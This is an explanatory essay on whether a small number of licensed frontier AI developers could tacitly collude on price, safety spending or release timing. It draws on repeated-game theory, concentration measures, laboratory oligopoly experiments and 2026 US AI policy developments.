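# Tacit collusion among licensed AI developers: how many firms real rivalry needs

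## What tacit collusion is and why licensing AI developers raises the question

Tacit collusion occurs when rival firms keep prices high, or effort low, because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes harder. The firms do this without making an agreement or needing to speak to each other. Tacit collusion arises mostly in markets with few sellers, and a government would create such a market if it licensed only a handful of companies to develop frontier AI models (the most capable general models of their time).

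Suppose four companies hold licences. Each sells access to its model at $10 per million tokens, a token being a fragment of a word, and spends $4 on serving them. Any of the four could cut its price to $8 and draw customers from the other three. One of them also has a stronger model ready six months early. But price lists are public and customers can switch within a day, so managers considering a price cut expect the other three companies to match it by the end of the week. Their company would then have roughly the same customers but earn $2 less per million tokens. The managers with the stronger model reason similarly: if they released it early, the others would rush out their own, and all four would spend money on a race that left nobody ahead. So the price stays at $10 and the model stays unreleased, even though the companies never discussed either decision with each other.

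Tacit collusion fails if one company expects the others to respond slowly, or cares far more about this quarter's sales than next year's. It also becomes harder to sustain as the number of companies grows.

### Collusion, coincidence and ordinary oligopoly

Explicit collusion reaches the same high price through an agreement. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) defines it as an agreement among competitors that relies on communication or payments between firms to suppress rivalry. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids such agreements. The four sales directors would break this law if they met in a hotel and settled on $10, but probably not if they arrived at $10 by watching one another's price lists.

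Economists and lawyers define tacit collusion slightly differently. Green and his co-authors distinguish between starting a collusive arrangement and running it. If firms communicate while running it, both professions call the collusion explicit. If firms communicate only to set it up, economists still call it explicit, but lawyers tend to call it a "tacit agreement", whose legality is less settled. Economists reserve the term "tacit collusion" for firms that never communicate. Lawyers call that "tacit coordination", and section 1 does not cover it. Messages passed through a trade association count as communication.

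Prices can also move together without collusion. If AI chips became 20% more expensive, all four licensees might raise their prices in the same week, and each would have done so regardless of what it expected the others to do.

Ordinary oligopoly pricing is harder to distinguish from tacit collusion. In it, a small number of firms earn more than they would in a crowded market, although none of them fears retaliation. A made-up market shows the difference. The price starts at $100 and falls by $1 for every unit that firms put on sale, and each unit costs $20 to supply. If each of four firms picks the output that earns it most, given what the others are selling, each supplies 16 units, the price settles at $36, well above cost, and each firm earns $256. No firm can then gain by changing its output alone. If the four acted as a single seller, each would supply 10 units, the price would be $60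 and each would earn $400. But each firm could then earn more by increasing its own output. If one firm raised its output from 10 units to 25 while the others stayed at 10, the price would fall to $45 and that firm would earn $625.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, call outcomes like the $36 one "individual rivalry" and treat them as a threat to competition distinct from tacit collusion. The test is whether a firm would profit from competing harder if its rivals never responded. Under tacit collusion it would, and it holds back only because it expects them to respond. In the other two cases it would gain nothing. Applying the test requires knowledge of costs and demand that courts and regulators often lack, because they see only similar prices.

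It is uncertain how often firms collude without talking. The textbook case, which Green and his co-authors take from earlier work by Carlton, Gertner and Rosenfield, is two petrol stations that can always see each other's prices and change their own instantly. Neither gains from cutting its price, because the other matches the cut at once, so the monopoly price can hold without any communication. Green and his co-authors think such circumstances are rare. They point to Canada, where the Competition Bureau found that petrol retailers in several local markets had telephoned one another to agree on prices and the timing of increases, even though that trade looks as favourable to tacit collusion as any. The theory can show that a high price would last once firms had settled on it, but as Ivaldi and colleagues concede, it explains little about how firms settle on a price or which one they choose.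 Firms in a market that could sustain tacit collusion may therefore go on competing for years.

### Why a licensed oligopoly depends on rivalry

A licensed oligopoly is a market in which only a few firms hold the government permission needed to operate. For frontier AI, it would be a middle course between a single central project and unrestricted development. A single project, run or backed by the state, would be the easiest to supervise, but every user and public body would depend on one organisation. Under unrestricted development, anyone with enough computing power is allowed to train and release what they like, and a regulator may learn of a dangerous model only after its release. With four or five licensees, inspectors could know each company well, and customers could still switch to another one.

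The second half of that bargain depends entirely on the licensees continuing to compete. If they do, a customer who finds one model overpriced or unreliable can switch to another, and a regulator told by one company that a safeguard is impossible can check whether another has built it. If they collude, their joint behaviour may, as Ivaldi and colleagues describe, approximate that of a single dominant firm. The public would then face the prices and sluggishness of a monopoly without the direct control that a central project might offer. Licensing would also keep out newcomers who might otherwise undercut the group.

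Ordinary competition law is a weak remedy for bare tacit collusion, because there is no agreement for a prosecutor to prove. Authorities therefore act against it mainly in advance, through merger control. Ivaldi and colleagues recommend that a merger authority examine whether a merger would make collusion significantly easier to sustain, rather than try to predict whether collusion will occur, which they consider close to impossible. A licensing authority would face nearly the same decision when choosing the number of firms at the outset, because granting four licences rather than five would resemble approving a merger that reduced five firms to four.

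### What licensees can compete on

Real rivalry exists when a firm that would gain by undercutting or outdoing the others does so. Licensees can compete on price, quality (a more capable or dependable model at the same price), safety, and how soon they release. They may collude on one of these and compete hard on another. For example, four companies could leave their prices unchanged for two years while each tries to release the best model first. A regulator would see a cartel's pattern in their prices but a race in their release dates, and could be misled by looking at only one.

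Tacit collusion can hold down effort on safety as well as keep prices up. Suppose that hospitals and banks would move their business to the company with the strongest protection against misuse. Each licensee could win them by spending more on safeguards. But if each expects the others to match its spending within months, it may conclude that they would all spend more without any of them keeping the new customers, and so spend no more than the licence requires. Speed of release is a harder case, because many people who want lower prices would also be glad to see more capable models arrive more slowly. Whether companies may lawfully coordinate on pace became a separate dispute in 2026.

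Collusion is easier in some of these fields than in others. Ivaldi and colleagues find that collusion on quantities works much like collusion on price, except that firms retaliate by producing more. Collusion on capacity, which for an AI developer mainly means data centres, is more complicated. Firms can collude by building too little, but they build rarely and in large increments, and once a company breaks ranks by building an enormous data centre, its rivals cannot reverse it. The same economists call collusion on research and development "very unlikely", because rivals cannot easily observe one another's projects, results are uncertain, and it may take years to tell that a firm has tried harder. If that judgement carries over to AI, licensees would be more likely to hold back from competing on price than on developing better models. However, the judgement dates from 2003 and concerns industries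 in which laboratories kept their work to themselves. It would apply somewhat less wherever companies had to disclose what their models can do, or where a model was finished and only its release date remained to be decided.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl index, or HHI. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the current American merger guidelines, defines it as the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in per cent. A market with one firm has an HHI of 100², or 10,000. A market with n firms of equal size has an HHI of n × (100/n)², or 10,000/n. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab.

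| Equal firms | Share of each | HHI | HHI if two of them merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 3,333 | 5,556 |
| 4 | 25% | 2,500 | 3,750 |
| 5 | 20% | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| 6 | 16.7% | 1,667 | 2,222 |

American agencies regard a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index exceeds 1,800. A market with five equal licensees would exceed that threshold, but one with six would not. The agencies also presume a merger unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, so they would presume a merger between any two of the six unlawful.

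Under the 2010 guidelines, the presumption applied only above 2,500, the exact figure for four equal firms, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). In the 2023 guidelines, the agencies returned to their 1982 threshold of 1,800, saying that it better reflected the law and the risks to competition. Anyone using these thresholds to choose the number of licences would therefore have reached a different answer in 2015 than in 2025.

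Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 3,000, the same as three and a third equal firms would have. But Ivaldi and colleagues argue that unequal shares usually reflect differences in costs or products, which make tacit collusion harder to sustain. The index can therefore rise while the danger of tacit collusion falls. Calculating it also requires measuring the shares, which for AI models may depend on whether one counts revenue, users or tokens. Where shares are hard to measure, or where a wide gap separates the main competitors from the rest, the Department of Justice allows for simply counting the significant competitors.

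### Where licensing stands in late 2026

No American law requires a licence to develop a frontier model. The best-known proposal to move in that direction is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a threshold of computing power would undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. It would be approving products, as it does with aircraft, and none of the elements Amodei lists limits how many companies may seek approval. He expects, however, that more aggressive regulation may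 become necessary if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they and the government select together. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The scheme is voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling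 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that companies could come to feel bound by the review windows and the partner scheme.

Events soon cast doubt on the description "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad launch. Adam Conner sets out this sequence in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argues that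 although no single step creates a licensing regime, together they amount to one. The journalist Timothy B. Lee had reached the same conclusion by the end of June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), where he took OpenAI's wait for approval as a sign that the policy reached beyond Anthropic.

The OpenAI episode is better evidence for this view, because the company held back a finished model and released it widely after officials agreed. The action against Anthropic is harder to interpret, because the company had been in conflict with the administration for months. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the motive was more a wish to punish the company than alarm about the model, and called the result the "worst version" of a licensing regime. The rules might settle the matter, but the administration finalised its framework in August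 without publishing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers.

Even if Conner and Lee are right, they describe a veto over individual releases, with no fixed number of permitted firms. Such a veto could still affect rivalry. Conner raises the possibility that a president might hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. A developer whose next launch depends on official goodwill also has a reason for restraint other than fear of retaliation by rivals, though the restraint would look the same to an outsider in either case.

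Since then the administration has relied on pledges. At the end of September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. In early October Trump named the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead a task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The first deadlines followed in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline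 for finishing their work. The Federal Trade Commission is one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the meeting where the task force and the companies settled the dates.

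## How repeated dealing sustains collusion, and what each added firm does to it

Fear of retaliation can keep prices high only if firms expect to meet again, and licensees would meet the same rivals every month, probably for years. Economists usually trace the formal argument to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). A supergame is a game that the same players repeat with no fixed end. A firm that cheats would gain until the others respond and lose afterwards, so each firm compares the gain with the loss.

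### The incentive condition

Take again the four licensees that charge $10 per million tokens and spend $4 on serving them. Suppose they sell 4 trillion tokens a month in total, share the customers equally, and offer models so alike that customers always pick the cheapest. The group earns $24 million a month and each company $6 million. If one company cuts its price to $9.99, it takes every customer and earns almost the whole $24 million that month. At the end of the month the other three notice and cut their own prices to $4, and the price stays there permanently, leaving every company with no profit.

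The cheater gains $18 million once and gives up $6 million in every later month. Whether it comes out ahead depends on its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of a dollar of profit due next month. A dollar due in two months is worth δ² today, a dollar due in three months is worth δ³, and the series δ + δ² + δ³ + … adds up to δ/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.75, the series adds up to 3, so the lost profit is worth 3 × $6 million = $18 million today, exactly what the cheater gained. If δ is higher, the cheater loses more than it gains and does better to leave its price alone.

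Ivaldi and colleagues give the general version. Let π be the group's profit per period and n the number of firms. A firm that sticks to the collusive price earns π/n in every period, which is worth π/n × 1/(1 − δ) today. A firm that cheats earns π once and nothing afterwards. Collusion therefore pays every firm better than cheating if

π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest at which collusion holds. It is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.80 for five. Because π appears on both sides and cancels, market size and the collusive price do not affect the result, so firms that can sustain a price of $10 can also sustain $7. This holds as long as the collusive price does not exceed what a monopolist would charge.

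An extra firm makes collusion harder in two ways. A fifth licensee would cut each company's monthly share from $6 million to $4.8 million, so each would have less to lose from a price war. It would also raise the one-off gain from cheating from $18 million to $19.2 million, because a cheating firm would have more customers to take from its rivals. But the effect weakens quickly as firms are added. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate that a merger from three firms to two lowers the critical discount factor by 25%, one from four to three by 11%, and one from five to four by only 6%. By this measure, a third licence does far more for competition than a fifth.

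In terms of market share, the same condition means that a firm with a share s of the collusive profit keeps colluding only if s is at least 1 − δ. When δ is 0.8, each firm needs at least a fifth of the market, so at most five firms can collude.

Collusion can survive beyond this limit if some of the companies also compete in another market. Suppose that two of three licensees are also the only two sellers of cloud computing, that both markets yield the same profit, and that δ is 0.6. Three firms with equal shares of the AI market alone could not collude, because they would need a δ of at least 0.67. But the two could leave the third company 40% of the AI market, which is just enough to keep it from cheating, and take 30% each. Each of the two would accept the smaller share because cheating would also lose it its half of the cloud market. Ivaldi and colleagues show that 0.6 is the lowest δ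 at which this arrangement holds in both markets.

### When firms choose quantities

Cheating is most tempting when firms sell identical products and compete on price, because a firm that cuts its price by one cent captures the whole market. The temptation is weaker when firms choose how much to supply and the price adjusts until everything sells. Ivaldi and colleagues regard industries that run close to full capacity as similar to this second case, and AI developers might fit it if they were short of chips.

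The made-up market from the previous section, in which the price starts at $100 and falls by $1 for every unit on sale, shows the difference. Each of its four firms earned $400 by colluding, $625 by cheating while the others kept colluding, and $256 when all competed. A cheater gains $225 once and then loses $144 in every later period. A firm is indifferent between cheating and colluding when 144 × δ/(1 − δ) = 225, which gives a δ of 0.61.

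For n firms, let a be the gap between the starting price and the cost of a unit, here $80. A colluding firm earns a²/4n, a cheater a²(n+1)²/16n², and a competing firm a²/(n+1)². The critical discount factor is the cheater's gain divided by the sum of that gain and the loss per period afterwards. With these three profits it simplifies to

(n+1)² / ((n+1)² + 4n).

| Firms | Critical discount factor, price competition | Critical discount factor, quantity competition | One-off gain from cheating, quantities | Loss per period afterwards, quantities |
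|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | $100 | $89 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | $178 | $133 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | $225 | $144 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | $256 | $142 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | $324 | $107 |

Two things slow the rise under quantity competition. First, a cheater that sells more units lowers the price of everything it sells, so its gain never exceeds $400, however many rivals it has. If the same firms competed on price, a cheater among four would gain $1,200. Second, retaliation has a different effect. In a price war no firm earns anything, however many there are, so adding firms only reduces the share each has to lose. In a quantity war each firm still earns some profit, but that profit shrinks quickly as firms are added. The loss from retaliation therefore grows between two firms and four, which partly offsets the stronger temptation to cheat. Dal Bó (2002), in *Tacit Collusion under Interest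 Rate Fluctuations*, proves that extra firms lower collusive prices under price competition, but leaves the question open for quantity competition for this reason.

Under quantity competition, firms that fall short of the critical discount factor can still collude in part. When firms sell identical products and compete on price, a group just below the threshold has to sell at cost, but Ivaldi and colleagues point out that this all-or-nothing result is specific to that simple case. In the made-up market, four firms with a δ of 0.5 could not hold the monopoly price of $60, but they could keep the price near $55 by restricting themselves to about 11.3 units each. Even with a δ of 0.25 they could keep it at about $44, against $36 under competition. Because the price in such a market falls gradually as firms become less patient, a regulator could not conclude that firms were competing just because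 they fell short of the threshold.

### The same condition in months and years

The meaning of a discount factor of 0.75 per period depends on the detection lag, the time between a firm's departure from the collusive conduct and its rivals' response, which might be a week or a year. Ivaldi and colleagues show for two firms that the lag, market growth and the risk of innovation each change how much weight firms put on the future. These effects can be combined for any number of firms.

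Let r be the yearly interest rate, h the yearly risk that a breakthrough ends the arrangement, g the yearly growth of the collusive profit and T the detection lag in years. Profit that the group would earn t years from now is then worth e^(−ρt) of today's profit, where ρ = r + h − g. While ρ is positive, the entire future stream is worth 1/ρ times the current yearly profit. A loyal firm receives one nth of that stream. A cheater takes all of it, but only until its rivals respond, which is worth (1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ. Loyalty pays at least as well if

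n ≤ 1 / (1 − e^(−ρT)).

The breakthrough in this calculation drives the other firms out of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same threshold for a breakthrough by a colluding firm as for one by an outsider, because a firm that makes the discovery collects the reward whether or not it cheated beforehand.

Suppose the interest rate is 15%, there is no growth, and h is 0.5, which amounts to a 39% chance of a breakthrough within any one year. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for the AI industry. At most two firms can collude if rivals need 12 months to respond, six if they need three months, and 18 if they need one month. As a rule of thumb, halving this lag nearly doubles the number of firms that can collude.

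| Illustrative inputs (r = 0.15 throughout) | 12-month lag | 3-month lag | 1-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1, g = 0 | none | 4 | 10 |
| h = 0.5, g = 0 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| h = 0, g = 0 | 7 | 27 | 80 |
| h = 0.5, g = 0.3 | 3 | 11 | 34 |
| h = 0.5, g = 0.6 | 20 | 80 | 240 |
| h = 0.5, g = 0.65 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The lag before rivals retaliate against an AI developer would depend on how it cheats. Rivals would see a cut in a published price list the same day, but might learn of a discount in a private contract only when they failed to win the customer. Large buyers can also lengthen the lag. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the American government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion. Each contract was then worth more to a cheater, and the losers had to wait longer for a chance to retaliate. A government could buy AI services in the same way, with a few large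 contracts in place of many small ones.

Growth counteracts breakthrough risk because it makes the future profits a cheater would forfeit larger relative to the profits it can seize now. When g reaches r + h, which is 0.65 in the example, the formula sets no upper limit on n. Future profits then no longer shrink in present value, so an endless stream of them outweighs any gain from cheating, however small a firm's share. No market grows that fast forever, and managers who could foresee the slowdown would have reason to cheat before it came. Growth also tends to attract new sellers, while the calculation holds their number fixed, as a licensing scheme would.

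The inputs would also change over time. Dal Bó studies firms whose discount factor moves up and down with interest rates and, to a lesser degree, with the chance that their product becomes obsolete. Volatility itself lowers collusive prices. Firms can earn no more than the monopoly profit in patient periods and must settle for less in impatient ones, so swings around the same average reduce their expected profit and leave them less to lose in a price war. Rumours that a rival was close to a breakthrough could have this effect on AI developers even if no breakthrough followed. Swings in demand also make collusion harder, according to Ivaldi and colleagues, because a firm gains most from cheating when sales are unusually high, and retaliation will come when they are back to normal.

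Considering firms' patience alone therefore does not give a small number of licences that would be safe from collusion. With the illustrative inputs, a regulator would need at least seven firms to rule out collusion if the lag is three months, and at least 19 if it is one month. Small changes in assumptions that nobody can measure well move this minimum from three firms to several hundred. If the incentive condition were the only obstacle to tacit collusion, such collusion would be normal in markets with a dozen sellers whose prices are public.

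### Why firms that could collude often do not

Firms may never reach a collusive price, even when the incentive condition would allow it to last. Competing in every period as if it were the last is also an equilibrium, meaning that no firm gains by changing its strategy alone. If each licensee expects the other three to sell at cost, it can do no better than sell at cost itself, however patient it is.

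Many other equilibria lie between competition and monopoly. Four licensees with a δ of 0.9 could sustain any price from just above $4 up to the monopoly price. They could also split the customers in any way that left each with at least a tenth, so one company might have 70% and the others 10% each. Under the general result, which game theorists call the folk theorem, almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium if players are patient enough and each ends up better off than the worst its rivals could force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin gave a standard proof in 1986.

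Joseph Farrell, an economist at Berkeley, argues in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Coordinated Effects* (2023) that the standard theory produces too many false alarms. It predicts shared-monopoly equilibria even in markets with many firms because it assumes that every firm knows how the others will play. He suspects that the usual obstacle in practice is reaching that common understanding, which game theorists have said little about. In his example, two firms both intend to collude, but one will start a price war if anyone charges less than $100, and the other if anyone charges less than $101. When the first firm charges $100, the second takes it for a cheat and starts a price war.

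Four licensees who may not talk to each other would face harder versions of this problem. Their models differ, so they would have no obvious common price. They would also have to guess which actions the others would treat as cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a quality improvement or a Christmas promotion for consumer goods would count, and a free tier or a faster model at the old price would raise the same doubt. A fifth company would add another set of guesses. Ivaldi and colleagues find it intuitive that larger groups have more trouble settling on terms, though they note that economists had studied this little. Firms sometimes manage to coordinate by trial and error. *Oligopoly Coordination, Economic Analysis, and the Prophylactic Role of Horizontal Merger Enforcement* (Baker, 2020) describes an urban petrol market where the leading sellers used price leadership to establish prices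 up to 15% above the uncoordinated level, but only after many years of trying.

Baker, who wrote that article with Farrell, also describes a kind of restraint that needs no common understanding. A company that loses customers to a rival's price cut will often lower its own price to win some of them back. The rival can foresee this and may decide the cut is not worth making. Baker calls such conduct "nonpurposive" because the response is not meant as punishment. The standard repeated game excludes it because all firms set their prices at the same time in each round and can respond to a price only after it has lapsed.

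The antitrust scholar Donald Turner described these reactions in 1962, and Farrell's article quantifies them. If three equal firms sell 990 units each and one cuts its price enough to double its sales, each rival loses 495 units before responding. If each rival then makes a cut that would regain all 495 if it were the only one to respond, half of what it regains comes from the first firm, which therefore keeps only half of its extra sales. With n equal firms, the first firm loses a fraction 1/(n − 1) of its extra sales, which is a third with four firms, a quarter with five, and about one unit in a hundred with 100. Each added firm makes a price cut more worthwhile, so restraint weakens gradually, with no threshold at which it collapses. The calculation covers a single round of responses, and Farrell knows of no good evidence on how strongly firms do respond. If he and Baker are right, though,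 a handful of licensees could hold their prices somewhat above the level of independent competition without solving any of the problems of tacit agreement.

The common understanding also has to include a punishment that the firms would carry out. A price war hurts the loyal firms as well as the cheat, and Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players who can talk would go through with it. After a deviation, all of them would do better to forgive it and return to the high price. But a firm that expects forgiveness has no reason to stay loyal. Farrell and Maskin therefore count an equilibrium as credible only if it never requires the players to continue in a way that is worse for all of them than another continuation of the same equilibrium.

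How much collusion survives this stricter test depends on the form of competition. When firms repeatedly set prices for identical products and can renegotiate at no cost, they can only sell at cost, unless they use strategies that involve randomising. *Costly Renegotiation in Repeated Bertrand Games* (Andersson and Wengström, 2011) shows that if renegotiating has any cost, however small, sufficiently patient firms can again sustain any collusive profit. For quantity competition, *Renegotiation in the repeated Cournot model* (2005) reports that with linear demand and nine firms, a version of the test rules out an equal split of the monopoly profit, however patient the firms are. Partial collusion remains possible, but as the number of firms grows without limit, the sustainable price approaches the competitive one.

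Nine licences is still well above a handful. The argument also applies best to firms that can talk. Licensees that obey competition law cannot meet after a price cut and agree to forgive it, so their threats of punishment are more believable. A ban on communication makes tacit collusion harder to start, but it may also make the punishment harder to renegotiate away.

### Whether more firms can favour a cartel

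Most economists infer from the incentive condition that adding firms makes collusion less likely. Coleff and Rubbini (2025) challenge this in a preliminary paper, arguing that the reward for colluding can grow with the number of firms because profits fall faster under competition than under collusion.

The made-up market supports them. With two firms, collusion raises each firm's profit from $711 to $800, a gain of $89, or 12.5%. With four firms, each gains $144, or 56%. With 11 firms, collusion raises each firm's profit from $44 to $145, a gain of $101, or 227%. The dollar gain is largest with four firms, while the percentage gain keeps rising as firms are added.

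Even if added firms make collusion harder to sustain, each firm can still gain more from it. In this market, if δ is 0.5, neither two firms nor five can quite sustain the monopoly price, but the best partial collusion they can sustain gives each of the five about $131 more than competing would, against $89 for each of the two. This result does not hold if firms compete on price with identical products. They then earn nothing under competition whatever their number, so each firm's gain from colluding is its share of the monopoly profit, which shrinks with every entrant. How far the result applies to AI developers would depend on how much customers think their models differ and on whether computing capacity limits sales.

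The calculation also leaves out how hard it is for firms to reach an understanding and monitor one another. Both probably get harder as the number of firms grows, and the difficulty matters most to firms that cannot speak to one another. Colombo and Grillo (2007) argue in *Collusion-Enhancing Institutions in Dispersed Oligopolies* that collusion among many firms needs deliberately designed institutions. An argument about the rewards of collusion therefore applies more readily to organised cartels than to tacit collusion.

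Records of cartels fit that reading. In *Collusion, Firm Numbers and Asymmetries Revisited*, Garrod and Olczak (2016) review samples of twentieth-century American cartels in which the median number of members ranged from six to ten. Among cartels that the European Commission prosecuted between 1990 and 2006, the median was five. Small cartels may be under-represented because they are easier to hide, but samples of legal cartels, which had no need to hide, also fail to match the standard prediction.

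Garrod and Olczak explain the pattern by how much firms gain from talking to one another, without assuming that large groups collude more easily. In their model, firms cannot see one another's prices or sales. Those that collude tacitly sometimes start a price war by mistake, because they cannot tell whether a fall in sales comes from weak demand or from a rival's cheating. Firms that form a cartel share their sales figures and avoid such wars, but risk being fined. Two similar firms do so well without talking that a cartel would add little, and the benefit of talking grows as tacit collusion becomes less profitable. Laboratory experiments by Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, are consistent with this, since pairs of firms found it easier to collude tacitly than larger groups did. Garrod and Olczak also cite a review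 of European merger cases, which found that when the Commission intervened over tacit collusion, the merger would almost always have left two similar firms.

The existence of large cartels is therefore weak evidence that a market with many licensees would collude tacitly. It does suggest that a regulator who issued six licences instead of two might replace the risk of tacit collusion with the risk of a secret agreement, because six companies would find it harder to keep prices high without communicating and would have more to gain from doing so. The law is better equipped to deal with secret agreements, since companies that exchange sales figures commit an offence and leave messages that a prosecutor can find.

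## Laboratory evidence on how many sellers it takes to compete

Economists can learn little from theory about whether firms ever reach a collusive price, so they have studied the question in the laboratory, where they choose the number of sellers, know every cost and can stop participants from talking. In a typical experiment, each student plays a firm, sets a price or an output each round, and earns cash in proportion to the firm's profit.

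### Why Selten thought four were few

The best-known answer is the title of Reinhard Selten's 1973 article, *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, Where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many*. In Selten's model, identical firms first decide whether to join a cartel, whose members can agree on binding output quotas, and then choose how much to supply. The cartel is at risk because a firm may prefer to stay outside and profit from the members' restraint.

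The made-up market from the earlier sections shows where the limit comes from. A cartel of all four firms earns $1,600, or $400 each. If one firm stayed out, the other three would do best to supply 40 units in total. The outsider would then supply 20 units and also earn $400, so it would gain nothing by staying out. With five firms, each member of the full cartel earns only $320, while a lone outsider still earns $400. Selten treated five firms as the borderline case and found that six or more would rarely form a cartel.

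Firms in this model can't cheat, because their quotas are binding. Selten's figure of four is therefore the limit for a group that would sign an enforceable contract, which competition law forbids. Licensees colluding tacitly would also have to resist cheating, so their limit could be lower.

### Sellers who cannot talk

Experiments without communication suggest a minimum number of firms for competition. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) reviewed earlier experiments in which firms chose quantities and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. They found some collusion with two firms. Groups of three tended to produce the non-collusive output, the level at which no firm gains by changing its own output alone. Groups of four or five never colluded. They usually produced at least the non-collusive output, and some produced so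 much that the price fell close to cost. In the made-up market, four firms behaving this way would sell at $36 or less, when they could have charged $60 by colluding.

Most of these experiments were short, and collusion may take time to learn. In 2015 Daniel Friedman, Huck and two colleagues published an experiment with 1,200 rounds. Their two-firm and three-firm markets were very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds and then slowly became collusive.

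Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the exercise with six pairs and six groups of four. Each round lasted four seconds. Participants did not know the demand curve, but after every round they saw what each rival had produced and earned. The monopoly price was 50.5, and the non-collusive price was 34 for two firms and 20.8 for four. Over the last 400 rounds, the price averaged about 41 in the pairs, because three pairs held the monopoly output while the other three settled near the non-collusive one. In the groups of four, the price averaged about 12. Their output fell slowly for about 600 rounds and then stopped falling. Only one group came close to the monopoly output, around round 800, and it did not stay there.

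A long horizon therefore moved three firms from competition to collusion but left four competing, which makes the step from three to four look important. Pooled evidence on that step is mixed. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with two of their own, involving 368 participants. They concluded that collusion falls from two firms to three and again from three to four, whether firms set prices or quantities and whether or not the firms are alike. But at an earlier stage of the same project, Horstmann (2016), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, had found markets with three and four firms equally competitive. Many studies find more collusion with two firms than with four, but the gap between three and four is small enough that one research group reached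 both conclusions about it.

In the same thesis, Horstmann found more collusion when participants set prices in rounds than when they could change them at any moment. The theory of detection lags predicts the opposite, because a quick response should deter cheating, but fast responses alone did not produce high prices. One possible reason for the greater collusion in rounds is that a round gives everyone time to see a high price and respond to it.

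### Whether the number itself does the work

Prices may fall as the number of sellers rises even where nobody can retaliate, so a finding that four firms charge less than two does not prove that they collude less. Dufwenberg and Gneezy tested this in 2000 by shuffling participants into new groups every round. This removed the threat of retaliation, because a seller who undercut a rival would probably face different people next time. The lowest price won all the customers, so in theory two or more sellers should sell at cost. With three or four sellers, prices did approach cost as participants gained experience, but with two they stayed above it. Fear of retaliation therefore cannot explain all of the difference between two sellers and four. Trying a high price may also be less risky when only one other seller can undercut it.

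Whether prices rise or fall with the number of firms can also depend on whether participants are rematched. Orzen (2007), in *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies*, used a market in which theory predicts higher prices with more firms if they meet only once. Models of this kind usually include customers who do not compare prices. A seller with many rivals has little chance of being the cheapest, so it may do better by charging those customers a high price. When Orzen rematched participants each round, prices did rise with the number of firms. When the same people stayed together, pairs charged substantially more than rematched pairs, while groups of four charged about the same as rematched groups of four. By the end, the fixed pairs were charging more than the fixed groups of four. This is good evidence that repeated dealing raises prices between two sellers and does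 little among four.

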